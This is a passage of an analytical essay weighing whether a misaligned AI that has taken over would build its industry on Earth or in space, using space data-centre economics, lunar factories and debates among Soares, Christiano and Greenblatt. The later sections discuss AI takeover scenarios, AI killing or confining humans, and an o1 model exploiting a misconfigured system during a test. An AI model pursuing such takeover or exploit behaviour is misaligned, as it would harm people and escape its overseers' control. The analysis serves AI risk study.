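where λ is the share lost each year and T the satellite's lifetime. With losses of 10% a year over five years, the penalty is 27%. With 20% a year it is 58%. It gets worse if newer chips keep making old ones less competitive, since a company on Earth can put new chips in an old building. If ageing costs a satellite another 20% of its value each year, on top of 10% failures, the penalty reaches 93%.

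Radiation could raise the failure rate. Google fired a proton beam at one of its AI chips, and the chip's memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rads. A chip orbiting at about 550 km behind a centimetre of aluminium would receive 750 rads in five years. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* objects that Google used protons of a single energy, while space contains many kinds of radiation at many energies.

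Standard error-correcting codes fix nearly all the bits that radiation flips, but the same Breakthrough Journal article argues that radiation would corrupt so many calculations that companies would have to run three copies of every system. That would rule out orbit, because the computing hardware alone would cost $77 billion, twice as much as a whole data centre on Earth. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per chip per year, or between 3 and 27 a day among 100,000 chips. At Meta's rate per chip, a cluster that size on Earth would be interrupted about 47 times a day, and operators cope by saving their progress and restarting. The article also says Meta's interruptions came every few minutes, when they came about every three hours.

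Radiation dose depends heavily on altitude. At 800 km a shielded chip would receive 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year, so within one or two years it would reach the dose at which Google first saw problems. SpaceX plans to put nearly all of its data-centre satellites above 600 km, and some as high as 1,002 km, so Google's test offers little reassurance about most of them.

### Links between satellites

A single satellite could answer a request to an AI model without help from other satellites. Training a large model is harder because thousands of racks each work on part of the data, and after every step they must average their results before any can continue.

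Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, compares a ground data centre of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites joined by lasers. In a cube-shaped formation with links as fast as Starlink's, 100 gigabits a second, the network could carry 10 terabytes a second between one half of the satellites and the other. A ground network could carry 28,800. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 500,000 operations for each byte that crosses the middle, so the satellites could manage at most

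10¹³ bytes/s × 5 × 10⁵ operations/byte = 5 × 10¹⁸ operations/s

which is 1/400 of the ground data centre's speed. Van Berkel concludes that training would cost more than 100 times as much in orbit, though only as a rough indication, and that competitive training there within ten years looks optimistic.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast the lasers are. Google has proposed links of up to 10 terabits a second between satellites a few hundred metres apart. By the same arithmetic, those would shrink the gap from 400-fold to fourfold, though nobody has yet steered tens of thousands of such beams at once. Software could also help, since Google DeepMind researchers have shown with smaller models that groups of chips can exchange results every few hundred steps rather than after every one. The startup Starcloud would avoid the problem by docking modules of about 40 megawatts to a central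 spine, but no one has attempted assembly in space on that scale.

### Debris and falling metal

Starlink satellites have spent about 27,000 satellite-years in orbit without a confirmed loss to debris. They avoid collisions by making more than 300,000 manoeuvres a year, or 35 to 40 each. A million satellites would make at least 35 million a year at that rate, and each would need more as the orbits filled. One collision could set off a chain of others, known as Kessler syndrome.

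As the number of data centres in orbit grows, each satellite runs a greater risk of hitting another satellite or the wreckage from earlier collisions. Forethought argues that the risk to each satellite doesn't grow, which is true of the risk from natural dust. A fleet this large would need excellent control and a way to remove failed satellites.

Operators usually remove satellites by letting them burn up in the atmosphere, which would be the fleet's most direct effect on Earth. The aluminium in a satellite turns into fine particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5 K and affected the ozone hole. A 100-gigawatt fleet at 40 kg per kilowatt, replaced every five years, would burn up about 800,000 tonnes a year. Nobody has shown that this would be dangerous at the surface,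 but it is 80 times the amount simulated.

### Weight and the cost of building satellites

Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reduces the economic question to one inequality. Leaving out communications and operating costs, orbit can compete only if

(launch cost + building cost per kg) × (kg per kilowatt) ≤ cost of ground facilities per kilowatt

Turyshev estimates that facilities on the ground, meaning power, cooling and buildings but not the computers, cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, and that the satellites would weigh 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. At 40 kg per kilowatt, building and launching the satellites must together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match the facilities on the ground. The Falcon 9 price for launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that.

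Even if launches became cheaper, the satellites would also have to be cheap to build. If they weigh 40 kg per kilowatt, Forethought's middle case leaves only about $100 per kilogram for building everything except the computers. A new airliner costs roughly $1,000 per kilogram and a car about $20. Satellite makers would have to bring their costs per kilogram much closer to a car's, and they have never built this kind of satellite in bulk.

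Musk assumes far lighter satellites, at 10 kg per kilowatt. Van Berkel accepts that figure and estimates that launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion at $200 per kilogram. At 40 kg per kilowatt, it would cost $8 billion. The lightest panels and radiators that Forethought considers weigh 11 kg per kilowatt without any computers. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes to save weight by placing the chips between the solar cells and a radiator that also holds the panel together. Thousands of these panels would form one long satellite, with no separate solar array or heavy power cables.

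*Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reviews four independent cost models, which estimate that computing in orbit costs from 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's plans, but the Forethought model gives about the same figure as the upper end of that range at today's launch prices. The critics are right about the present cost. They disagree with the optimists mainly about how light satellites can become and how cheaply factories can build them and reusable rockets can launch them.

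### The projects so far

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved Starmind, SpaceX's data-centre constellation, on 25 November 2026. The licence covers up to a million satellites, each 70 to 75 metres in size, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX plans to launch the first, with NVIDIA hardware, in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*.

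The licence requires much less at first. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, although Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) reports that all of them must be there by 2040. According to Canales, the FCC did not review the environmental effects, and it accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX told investors that the timeline for its 100-gigawatt goal involves "unproven or new innovations" and may be impossible to determine.

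Google's Project Suncatcher is smaller and more experimental. Its design has 81 satellites flying about 650 km up in a cluster two kilometres across, close enough together for very fast laser links. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest proposed launch date, and reports that the rocket company Blue Origin has applied to fly 51,600 data-centre satellites.

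Starcloud put a 60 kg satellite with a single NVIDIA H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was worth about $2.3 billion, was building a factory in Washington State and had applied to fly 88,000 satellites with a combined power of 20 gigawatts. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them.

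These machines have shown that AI chips can work in space, but they are too few and too new to show how many chips would fail in five years or what a gigawatt would cost.

### From companies to a machine economy

Some of the appeal of computing in orbit is that it avoids delays on Earth. New data centres in many parts of the United States wait up to five years for a grid connection, and by mid-2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion. Breakthrough Journal argues that these are short-term shortages and suggests that Musk could make gas turbines instead. An AI that had taken over would not need planning permission or launch permits, so it would avoid both the queues on the ground and the limit of 145 launches a year.

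The price of chips would also change. Chips make up about 70% of the cost of a ground data centre, so in today's model halving all the other costs would lower the total by only about 15%. If automated factories made chips cheap, orbit's cost advantage in the optimistic case would grow from 18% to more than half. But cheap chips would also make it less wasteful to switch computers off at night, so a ground solar farm could do without most of its batteries, its largest cost.

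The model also assumes that every satellite starts on Earth, and it does not cover factories in space. Dollar costs include wages, interest and profit, which might matter little to an AI that owned its own industry.

Energy is a better measure of the resources such an AI would use on launches. A Starship burns nearly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 150 tonnes, which is about 330 million joules per kilogram of cargo. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a satellite would have to run for about five months to produce as much energy as its launch used. Its solar panels would need more than two months to produce the energy used to launch the panels alone, while Binder's thin film on the ground, with storage and long power lines, would produce as much energy in 10.4 days as was used to make it.

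## Whether a growing machine economy would build on Earth or in space

Cost would give an AI a reason to leave Earth alone only if the next terawatt of power became cheaper to build in space while Earth was still livable. At today's launch prices, even the first terawatt would cost more in space, since a gigawatt of computing in orbit costs about three times as much as one on the ground. Space would probably become cheaper once machines had filled Earth, but that would be too late for anyone living here.

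### Why a larger supply doesn't protect a nearer one

Mining companies dig for iron in Western Australia even though the asteroid belt holds millions of times as much iron as all the ore reserves on Earth. They compare the cost of one more tonne from each place (the marginal cost), which doesn't depend on the total amount of iron in the belt.

An AI that wanted power as cheaply as possible would make the same comparison. Suppose it has built an amount of power x on Earth and y in space, and that one more terawatt costs m_E(x) on Earth and m_S(y) in space. It builds wherever the next terawatt is cheaper. If Earth is cheaper at the start, it builds only there until m_E has risen to m_S(0), the cost of the first terawatt in space. After that it builds in both places and keeps the two costs level:

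m_E(x) = m_S(y)

The huge supply of sunlight and rock in space keeps m_S from rising as y grows, but it doesn't lower m_S(0), so it doesn't bring forward the date when the AI starts to build there. After that date, the AI would still keep the panels already standing in deserts on Earth, even if it never added another, because they cost little to run.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. That holds once the AI has machines to spare. Until then, it would send each machine wherever it helped the economy grow fastest, so a young machine economy would leave Earth alone only if industry grew faster in space.

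### Paying back a launch

Energy payback time allows a direct comparison between orbit and the ground. By Forethought's figures, a Starship burns 30 kg of propellant for each kilogram of cargo, and the methane in it supplies about 330 million joules. A solar array that produces 100 watts per kilogram needs

330,000,000 J ÷ 100 W = 3,300,000 s ≈ 38 days

to make up for its launch, plus a few more days for the energy used to build it. Binder's minimal solar system on the ground takes 10.4 days. If energy were the only limit, a ground fleet would grow nearly thirteenfold in the time an orbital fleet took to double.

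In practice orbit would do worse than this. An economy that had run out of natural gas would have to make methane from water, carbon dioxide and electricity, which wastes nearly half the energy, so the payback time would be about ten weeks. Rocket factories on the ground also can't use power from orbit unless satellites beam it down, which loses energy and heats the planet. A fleet of computers built and launched from Earth doesn't reproduce itself, so it can grow only as fast as the industry that supplies it.

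But better hardware could reverse the comparison. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about 34 million joules, a tenth of the energy in the fuel the rocket burns. A launcher that wasted no energy would cut the 38 days to four.

Lighter panels would help as much. A square metre of Binder's film weighs 100 grams, of which *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* attributes 11 to steel staples that the film wouldn't need in space. In constant sunlight above the atmosphere, a square metre would produce about 340 watts. It would take little more than a day to generate the energy used to manufacture and launch it.

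The film would need a frame, wiring, steering and protection from radiation, and the computers would need radiators. These additions could weigh eight times as much as the film before the payback time reached 10.4 days. The break-even point is about 400 watts per kilogram. The lightest panels and radiators that Forethought considers would produce about 90 watts per kilogram together, so breaking even would require hardware four or five times lighter or a launcher that wastes much less energy, both of which the laws of physics allow.

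### How much harder Earth would get

A correct reply to the mining example is that each addition to industry on Earth takes more resources than the last, because heat builds up, the best land goes first and ores run short. At some point the AI would look elsewhere, but for machines the resources needed rise slowly.

If the AI had used all the sunny land and had to build where there is half as much sunlight, it would need twice as many panels. Panels account for only about a sixth of the energy that goes into Binder's system, so the payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 13. If the site were also 3,000 km from the factories, the payback time would rise to about 31 days, which is still shorter than for a 100-watt-per-kilogram array launched into orbit. With rockets and arrays like these, an AI that cared only about payback time would cover nearly all the land before it put its next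 panel in orbit.

Ore shortages wouldn't change this much, since aluminium can replace most of the copper.

Heat does more harm to people than to machines. A typical solar panel loses about 0.3% of its output for each degree of warming, so the 6 K of warming that might collapse ecosystems would reduce the AI's solar power by about 2%. Data centres would need somewhat more cooling on hot days. Rising seas would flood some factories over decades or centuries, but an industry that doubles every few months could build new ones inland.

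The AI would have a strong reason to avoid a runaway greenhouse, which would eventually destroy everything it had on the surface. A runaway greenhouse might begin at 12 to 17 PW of waste heat, but people would be in serious trouble at about 4 PW. Between those levels, an indifferent AI could do very well while most living things were dying, so its interest in protecting its own equipment wouldn't protect anyone else.

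### NASA's lunar factory

Sending a small set of machines that makes the rest from local material is a cheaper way to build in space than launching everything from Earth. The best-known design comes from a 1980 NASA summer study, published in 1982 as *Self Replicating Lunar Factory*.

In this design, a 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and unpacks into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the edge and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which uses acid to extract metals and other elements. Other machines cast and cut the parts, and robots assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed uses 1.7 megawatts and makes 100 tonnes of equipment a year, enough to build a copy of itself.

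Large projects on the Moon would take impractically long if the machines there couldn't build copies of themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes an earlier NASA example in which 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells.

How fast the copies multiply depends on whether they work together. If each factory builds only its own copies, the number doubles every working year. If every finished factory helps to build the next one, the time to reach N factories is

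T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

working years. For large N this is close to ln N + 0.58, so the number doubles every 0.69 working years. After ten working years there would be 512 factories in the slower case and 12,367 in the faster one, which could make 1.2 million tonnes a year.

According to the study's text, output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years". But its table counts two calendar years for each working year, as expected for a solar-powered factory that stops during the two-week lunar night. Reaching that output would therefore take 20 calendar years, and the doubling time is between 17 months and two years.

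The study calls its numbers crude estimates. Its estimates of the seed's power needs range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because nobody knew how much power the chemical plant would use. At 1.7 megawatts, each kilogram of new factory takes about 540 million joules to make, compared with about 13 million for a kilogram of steel on Earth and 76 million for aluminium.

The energy needed to build a solar array on the Moon matters more than the energy needed to launch it. With no air in the way, an electromagnetic launcher could throw material off the surface using 2.8 million joules per kilogram. Even if the launcher wasted half its energy, an array producing 100 watts per kilogram would generate enough to cover its launch in 16 hours. But if building the array took as much energy per kilogram as NASA's factory, it would need another two months to generate that energy. Lunar industry would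 have to become several times more energy-efficient to beat Binder's panels on Earth.

### Starting with cruder machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting smaller, with a set of machines that weighs 7.7 tonnes and can't copy itself. These machines make cruder ones, 2.5 times as heavy as the originals, from poor alloys, and the cruder machines then make slightly better ones. Over six generations, lunar industry advances from roughly 1700s technology to today's.

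"Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization" models two cases of industrial growth on the Moon. In the slower case, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. In the faster case, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. Machines could then extend the industry to the asteroid belt, which has far more water and carbon than the ice at the lunar poles.

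The model is a spreadsheet, and its results depend heavily on some of its inputs. Metal and plastic printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour, which could make each generation last as long as ten years. The faster case assumes 0.5 kg an hour, and Metzger and colleagues think casting most parts in moulds would raise the rate to 1 kg an hour. Factories on high ground near the poles might get enough sunlight to run 70% of the time. If that fell to 40%, the industry would end up less than a tenth of the size.

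They expected robots to need only about a mouse's ability to learn by the end of this process. An AI that could run Earth's factories without people would already learn far better than a mouse, so for such an AI, the chemistry and machinery are in doubt.

Recent evidence is limited. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) suggests that growing an industry in this way could cut the mass launched from Earth by more than a factor of ten. Equipment tests have been small. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023, and Blue Origin reported in 2023 that it had made solar cells from imitation lunar soil. These are useful steps, but making a single product is much easier than making all the parts of the machine that produces it.

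### The parts that are hardest to make off Earth

Engineers call a system closed if it can make everything it needs to copy itself. The 1980 study cites estimates that space factories could make 90 to 96% of their own mass. It calls the rest "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

NASA's team nevertheless wanted the seed to make all of its own materials and parts. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they gave it a 7-tonne chip plant that used 20 kilowatts, and removed exotic elements from the design until lunar soil could supply the rest. This plan now looks very optimistic. A single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs more than 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed, and needs very pure chemicals and parts from many specialised suppliers.

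Metzger and colleagues postpone making electronics on the Moon. Electronics make up about 5% of their first set of machines by weight, and all of them come from Earth. Lunar factories make circuit boards by the third generation and chips only by the fifth, with fewer transistors than chips from Earth. They consider making chips on the Moon essential, because an industry that grows exponentially would otherwise need exponentially growing imports. They calculate that even the chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

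An AI with a large industry on Earth might make only the processors there and build the rest of the hardware on the Moon. Suppose a packaged processor weighs 100 grams and draws 2.5 kilowatts. At 100 watts per kilogram, its panels, radiators and frame would weigh about 25 kg. Making those parts on the Moon would cut the mass launched from Earth by a factor of about 250. Launching the processors for 10 PW of computing to low orbit would take about 2.7 million Starship flights, compared with nearly 700 million for the complete hardware. The chip factories would stay on Earth, so the AI would still have a reason to keep some industry there and run it at high output.

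Raw materials are a smaller problem, though some are harder to get on the Moon than on Earth. *Tech I'm skeptical of and why*, a blog post that doubts several space technologies, points out that the Moon's crust is much like Earth's but has had fewer of the geological processes that concentrate metals into veins of ore. Aluminium, iron and silicon are plentiful in ordinary lunar soil. Carbon is scarce outside the polar ice, which rules out covering the Moon with Binder's film, because the film is about two thirds plastic by weight.

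### Earth's head start

The table shows how long each kind of industry would take to reach 10 PW from its starting point. The first two rows use Binder's estimates for Earth. The Moon row with the fastest growth uses an illustration from Metzger and colleagues, who suppose that energy use triples every year once the start-up phase is nearly over.

| Industry | Starting power | Doubling time | Time to reach 10 PW |
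|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, minimal solar design | 20 TW | 16 days | 5 months |
| Earth, present methods | 20 TW | 7 months | 5 years |
| Moon, tripling every year | 32 MW | 8 months | 18 years, plus start-up |
| Moon, NASA seed, factories cooperating | 1.7 MW | 17 months | 45 years |
| Moon, NASA seed, each factory copying itself | 1.7 MW | 2 years | 65 years |

Some of these industries would run out of room first. Solar panels on Earth's land can supply only 6 PW. About three billion of NASA's seeds would cover the Moon, and they would use about 5 PW. The order of the rows is still clear enough, because even where lunar industry grows almost as fast as industry on Earth, it starts about 19 doublings behind.

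Sending more seeds from Earth could shorten that gap. Landing a kilogram near the lunar poles means launching about four into low orbit, according to Metzger and colleagues, so one NASA seed would take about three Starship flights. Ten thousand seeds would take about 27,000 flights, which would burn as much energy as humanity uses in 18 hours. Starting with ten thousand seeds instead of one would save 13 doublings, or 18 years at the faster of NASA's two rates.

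Launching seeds takes so few resources that an AI that wanted to expand would have little reason to wait until Earth was full. It could send the first ones as soon as it knew how to build them. But this wouldn't slow its industry on Earth, which could build thousands of seeds with a tiny share of its output.

### What the departure would do to Earth

Leaving Earth also has side effects, and their size depends on whether the AI exports seeds or finished equipment.

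A Starship flight releases about 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2,200 tonnes of water vapour. Ten thousand flights a year, Musk's target for 2030, would increase humanity's carbon dioxide emissions by less than 0.1%. The water vapour matters more because a rocket releases much of it in or above the stratosphere, the dry layer that contains most of the ozone. Water vapour can stay there for years, trapping heat and helping to form the icy clouds on which chlorine destroys ozone.

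Ten thousand lunar seeds would need 27,000 Starship flights. If half of the flights' water vapour reaches the stratosphere, they would add 30 million tonnes of water there. The 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption added about 150 million tonnes and raised the stratosphere's total by roughly a tenth. The water from the flights would be worth worrying about, but it wouldn't make Earth unlivable.

Exporting finished equipment would be far worse. Arrays that generate one petawatt at 100 watts per kilogram would weigh 10 billion tonnes and take 67 million flights, or two every second for a year.

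| Effect of launching 1 PW of arrays in a year | Amount | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from burning the fuel | 105 TW on average | under 0.1 K of warming if it continued |
| Carbon dioxide, if the methane comes from natural gas | 180 billion tonnes | about 0.2 K of warming if all of it stays in the air |
| Water vapour in or above the stratosphere | about 70 billion tonnes | about 50 times what the stratosphere holds now |

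The heat from launches would be the smallest of these problems. Launching only about 20 TW of solar arrays, enough to match all the power humanity uses, would release as much water high in the atmosphere as the stratosphere now contains. Much of this water from the exhaust would freeze and fall, but enough could remain to warm the surface and damage the ozone layer. Returning rockets would add nitrogen oxides, which form when air gets very hot and also destroy ozone.

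Falling satellites could be worse still. If the AI replaced 1 PW of arrays every five years and let the old ones burn up, two billion tonnes a year would turn into smoke and dust in the upper atmosphere. That is 200,000 times the amount in the simulation van Berkel cites. But once the AI could recycle metal in orbit, it would have a good reason not to let the arrays burn up, because launching a kilogram of metal takes about 300 times as much energy as melting a kilogram of scrap aluminium.

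The equipment's location also matters. Moving 10 PW of computing to low orbit would do little to cool the planet, because much of its infrared would still reach Earth.

### When growth would leave in time

Industry in space would have to double faster than industry on Earth for growth to move there before Earth was badly damaged. Otherwise it would never catch up. If industry on Earth can double every 16 days, as in Binder's minimal design, solar panels could cover the land within about a year. No published plan for a lunar factory comes close to that doubling rate.

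The result is very different if Earth's industry grows more slowly, say by 30% a year, perhaps because people still consume much of its output. Suppose an AI sends ten thousand seed factories to the Moon, with a combined power of 17 gigawatts that triples every year. They would overtake Earth's industry in under nine years. Earth would then be using about 190 terawatts, and its waste heat would warm the planet by only a tenth of a degree. This would require lunar factories that grow more than twice as fast as those in NASA's design, with chips either shipped from Earth or made in a much better chip plant than anyone has designed.

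Competition between AIs would make that outcome less likely. In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano argues that growing a couple of days faster gains almost nothing for a society as a whole, but in a conflict it could win one side a much larger share of the resources. An AI in such a conflict would use whatever factories it could build soonest, and most of those would be on Earth.

Growth on Earth also wouldn't stop just because the space economy had overtaken Earth's. An indifferent AI would keep covering deserts and then farmland with solar panels for as long as another terawatt took fewer resources on Earth than in space. For it to stop in time, space power would have to start taking fewer resources than the panels before waste heat reached a few petawatts and before the panels reached the land people need for food. To beat Binder's film, space power would have to produce as much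 energy in about ten days as was used to make it and move it into place.

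## What sparing Earth would cost, and whether an agent would pay

An AI that could grow fastest by filling Earth first would have to grow more slowly to keep the planet livable. It could still use the rest of the Solar System and travel to other galaxies, but it would set out later, after some of those galaxies had moved out of reach.

### How a delay becomes a loss

The expansion of space is speeding up, and it carries distant galaxies away until nothing sent from Earth can catch them, not even light. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a light signal sent now could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, measured by where they are today. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies. A signal sent a year later would get one light year less far. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius,

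share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about one in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, or three galaxies, out of reach. Spacecraft slower than light could reach fewer galaxies, but they would lose almost the same share of them for each year of delay.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | one part in a trillion |
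| 1 month | one part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | one part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | one part in a billion |
| 5,000 years | one part in a million |

These figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. They also leave out the light that stars waste during the delay. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so each year of delay would also lose about one 5-billionth of its remaining light. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light, far more than a star does, so an advanced civilisation might hardly miss the lost starlight.

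Soares wrote that an AI could reach more galaxies by burning the biosphere. If that saved the AI two weeks, which is a generous estimate, it would gain about a tenth of one galaxy.

Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that humanity need not rush, because what matters is the share of galaxies lost to delay, which is tiny. An AI might instead care about the number of galaxies lost, in which case a year's delay would look like a large loss.

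### How long the delay would be

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He also estimates that the extra resources an AI could get by killing people are between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion, which is within that range.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. By takeover he means that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power. He thinks keeping people alive after a takeover would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth itself would take more, but probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only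 as uploads (working copies of their minds on computers) might take about a trillionth.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a reader survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests a month but equates it with one part in a trillion. By Ord's rate, that fraction is about 17 times too low.

Nobody in this exchange shows how they got a month, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the AI builds solar film only on deserts and other barren ground, which would supply 1.1 PW, when it could have covered all the land and had 6 PW. Its industry on Earth would be less than a fifth as large, so it could send less than a fifth as many machines into space. The industry in space would have to make up the difference by growing for longer:

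delay ≈ doubling time in space × log₂ (6 / 1.1) ≈ 2.4 doubling times

| Doubling time in space | Delay | Share of resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days, as in Binder's solar design for Earth | 6 weeks | one part in 47 billion |
| 8 months, as Metzger and colleagues suppose for a mature lunar industry | 20 months | one part in 3 billion |
| 2 years, as in the slower case for NASA's lunar factory | 5 years | one part in a billion |

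A delay of only one month therefore requires an industry in space that doubles in less than two weeks, and no design comes close to that. But even with NASA's slowest factories, the AI would lose only about a billionth of the resources it could otherwise obtain. Christiano and Greenblatt may well have underestimated the delay without being far off about the loss.

Panels on all that barren ground would still warm Earth by about 2 K once feedbacks are included. If the AI stopped at a tenth of that power, the warming would be about 0.2 K, and the delay would grow by another 3.3 doubling times. In the slowest case, the total delay would be nearly 12 years, or a little over two billionths.

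### Shelters, uploads and sunshades

An AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth livable. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared only slightly about human survival might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter. *Quick polls on AGI doom* lists some bleaker versions. In one, a thousand people wait in a bunker until Earth cools and then repopulate it. In another, a thousand live on a space station forever. In a third, the AI freezes people and thaws them once Earth has recovered.

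Yudkowsky calculates that keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each. This counts only the energy in people's food. Crops grown under lamps store roughly 1% of the electricity as food, so feeding eight billion people indoors would take about 80 TW, four times what humanity now uses for everything. An industry with 6 PW of power would have to give up a little over 1% of it. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up one part in 5 trillion of its power, which is about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that normally reaches Earth.

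The buildings would also take relatively little energy. If each person needed ten tonnes of shelter, and each kilogram took as much energy to make as steel, the total would be about 10²¹ joules, which a 6 PW industry uses in two days. Moving eight billion people indoors would probably take longer than producing the material. A bunker for a thousand people would need almost no resources, but it would save only one person in eight million.

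The AI would also have to guard the survivors, who might build a second superintelligence. That risk is one of Soares's reasons for expecting an AI to kill people. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans very unlikely to cause serious trouble, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on the same post imagines several superintelligent police for every human and thinks even that would take few resources.

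Uploads might need even fewer resources once they existed. To keep the loss to a trillionth of reachable resources, though, scanning everyone could delay the expansion by no more than about two days, and nobody knows how to copy a human mind at any speed. Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if the person consents or would be content with it on reflection, though many people would disagree.

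A sunshade would protect the whole planet. To cancel 10 PW of waste heat, it would have to block a twelfth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The best place for it is about 1.5 million km from Earth, on the line to the Sun, where it could keep pace with Earth's orbit. It would need an area of at least 11 million km², slightly more than Canada, and perhaps twice that, because part of its shadow would miss Earth. At 10 grams per square metre, it would weigh 100 to 200 million tonnes. Moving the same 10 PW of industry off Earth would take 100 billion tonnes of solar arrays at 100 watts per kilogram.

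Launching 200 million tonnes of film from Earth by rocket would roughly double the water in the stratosphere, so the AI would do better to make the film on the Moon. An electromagnetic launcher there would need no more energy than a 10 PW industry uses in two minutes. But making that much film in a year would take two million of NASA's lunar factories, and industry on Earth could overheat the planet long before so many existed. In the meantime, the AI could spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this with some 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the planet cooled by about half a degree for a year or two.

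Shades and particles would correct the average temperature but little else. They would dim the light on crops and solar panels by about 8%, and the land around the machines would still be hot. People whose farms lay under solar film would still starve.

### Arnault's $77

The billionaire in Yudkowsky's comparison is Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, and $77 is the same share of his $170 billion fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", so whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants it. Even if Arnault spent $77 on each of a series of randomly chosen goals until his money ran out, he would pay for fewer than three billion of them. There are far more possible goals than that, so there is no guarantee he would fund any particular one.

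People could offer their labour in exchange for sunlight, but their work might be worth less than the land and energy needed to keep them alive, just as many horses' work was no longer worth their feed once cars arrived. The law of comparative advantage doesn't rule this out. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the more productive country saves one hour of labour out of 26 by trading hot-dog buns for hot dogs, and the less productive one saves five out of 50. But the law assumes that both populations go on existing, so it doesn't show that their work is worth the resources that keep them alive.

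Humans seem unlikely to be useful enough to an AI to justify leaving Earth its sunlight. Earth receives about 21 megawatts of sunlight per person. If a swarm turned a third of that into electricity, it could run about 2,800 of NVIDIA's Rubin processors at 2.5 kilowatts each, and a person would have to be more useful to the AI than all of them. Someone living in a shelter on food grown under lamps would only have to be as useful as four processors, but a superintelligence might not find anyone even that useful.

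Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which in a 2024 hacking test was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system, used it to start the program, and made the program output the secret text that counted as success. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, since that would save it work.

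This is a reason to expect that some AI would want all the sunlight, but it has less bearing on whether that AI would spare Earth. An AI that pursued all its goals so tenaciously would also pursue a slight wish to keep people alive tenaciously, if it had one.

### Where slight care might come from

Soares thinks such a wish is hard to instil. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he allows that an AI might well care a little about something *like* humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as survival. He compares the AI to people who set out to preserve nature but might also want to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their taste. Their nature reserve would resemble the original less as they gained more power.

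Christiano considers Soares far too confident. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, on sparing people they mostly don't care about, or on honouring gods they don't believe in. An AI's preferences would come from a messy training process in which humans were prominent, both as its makers and as the species it had dealt with most. Christiano knows of no example of an intelligent system that could be relied on not to care at all. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care slightly, but not one as low as 10%.

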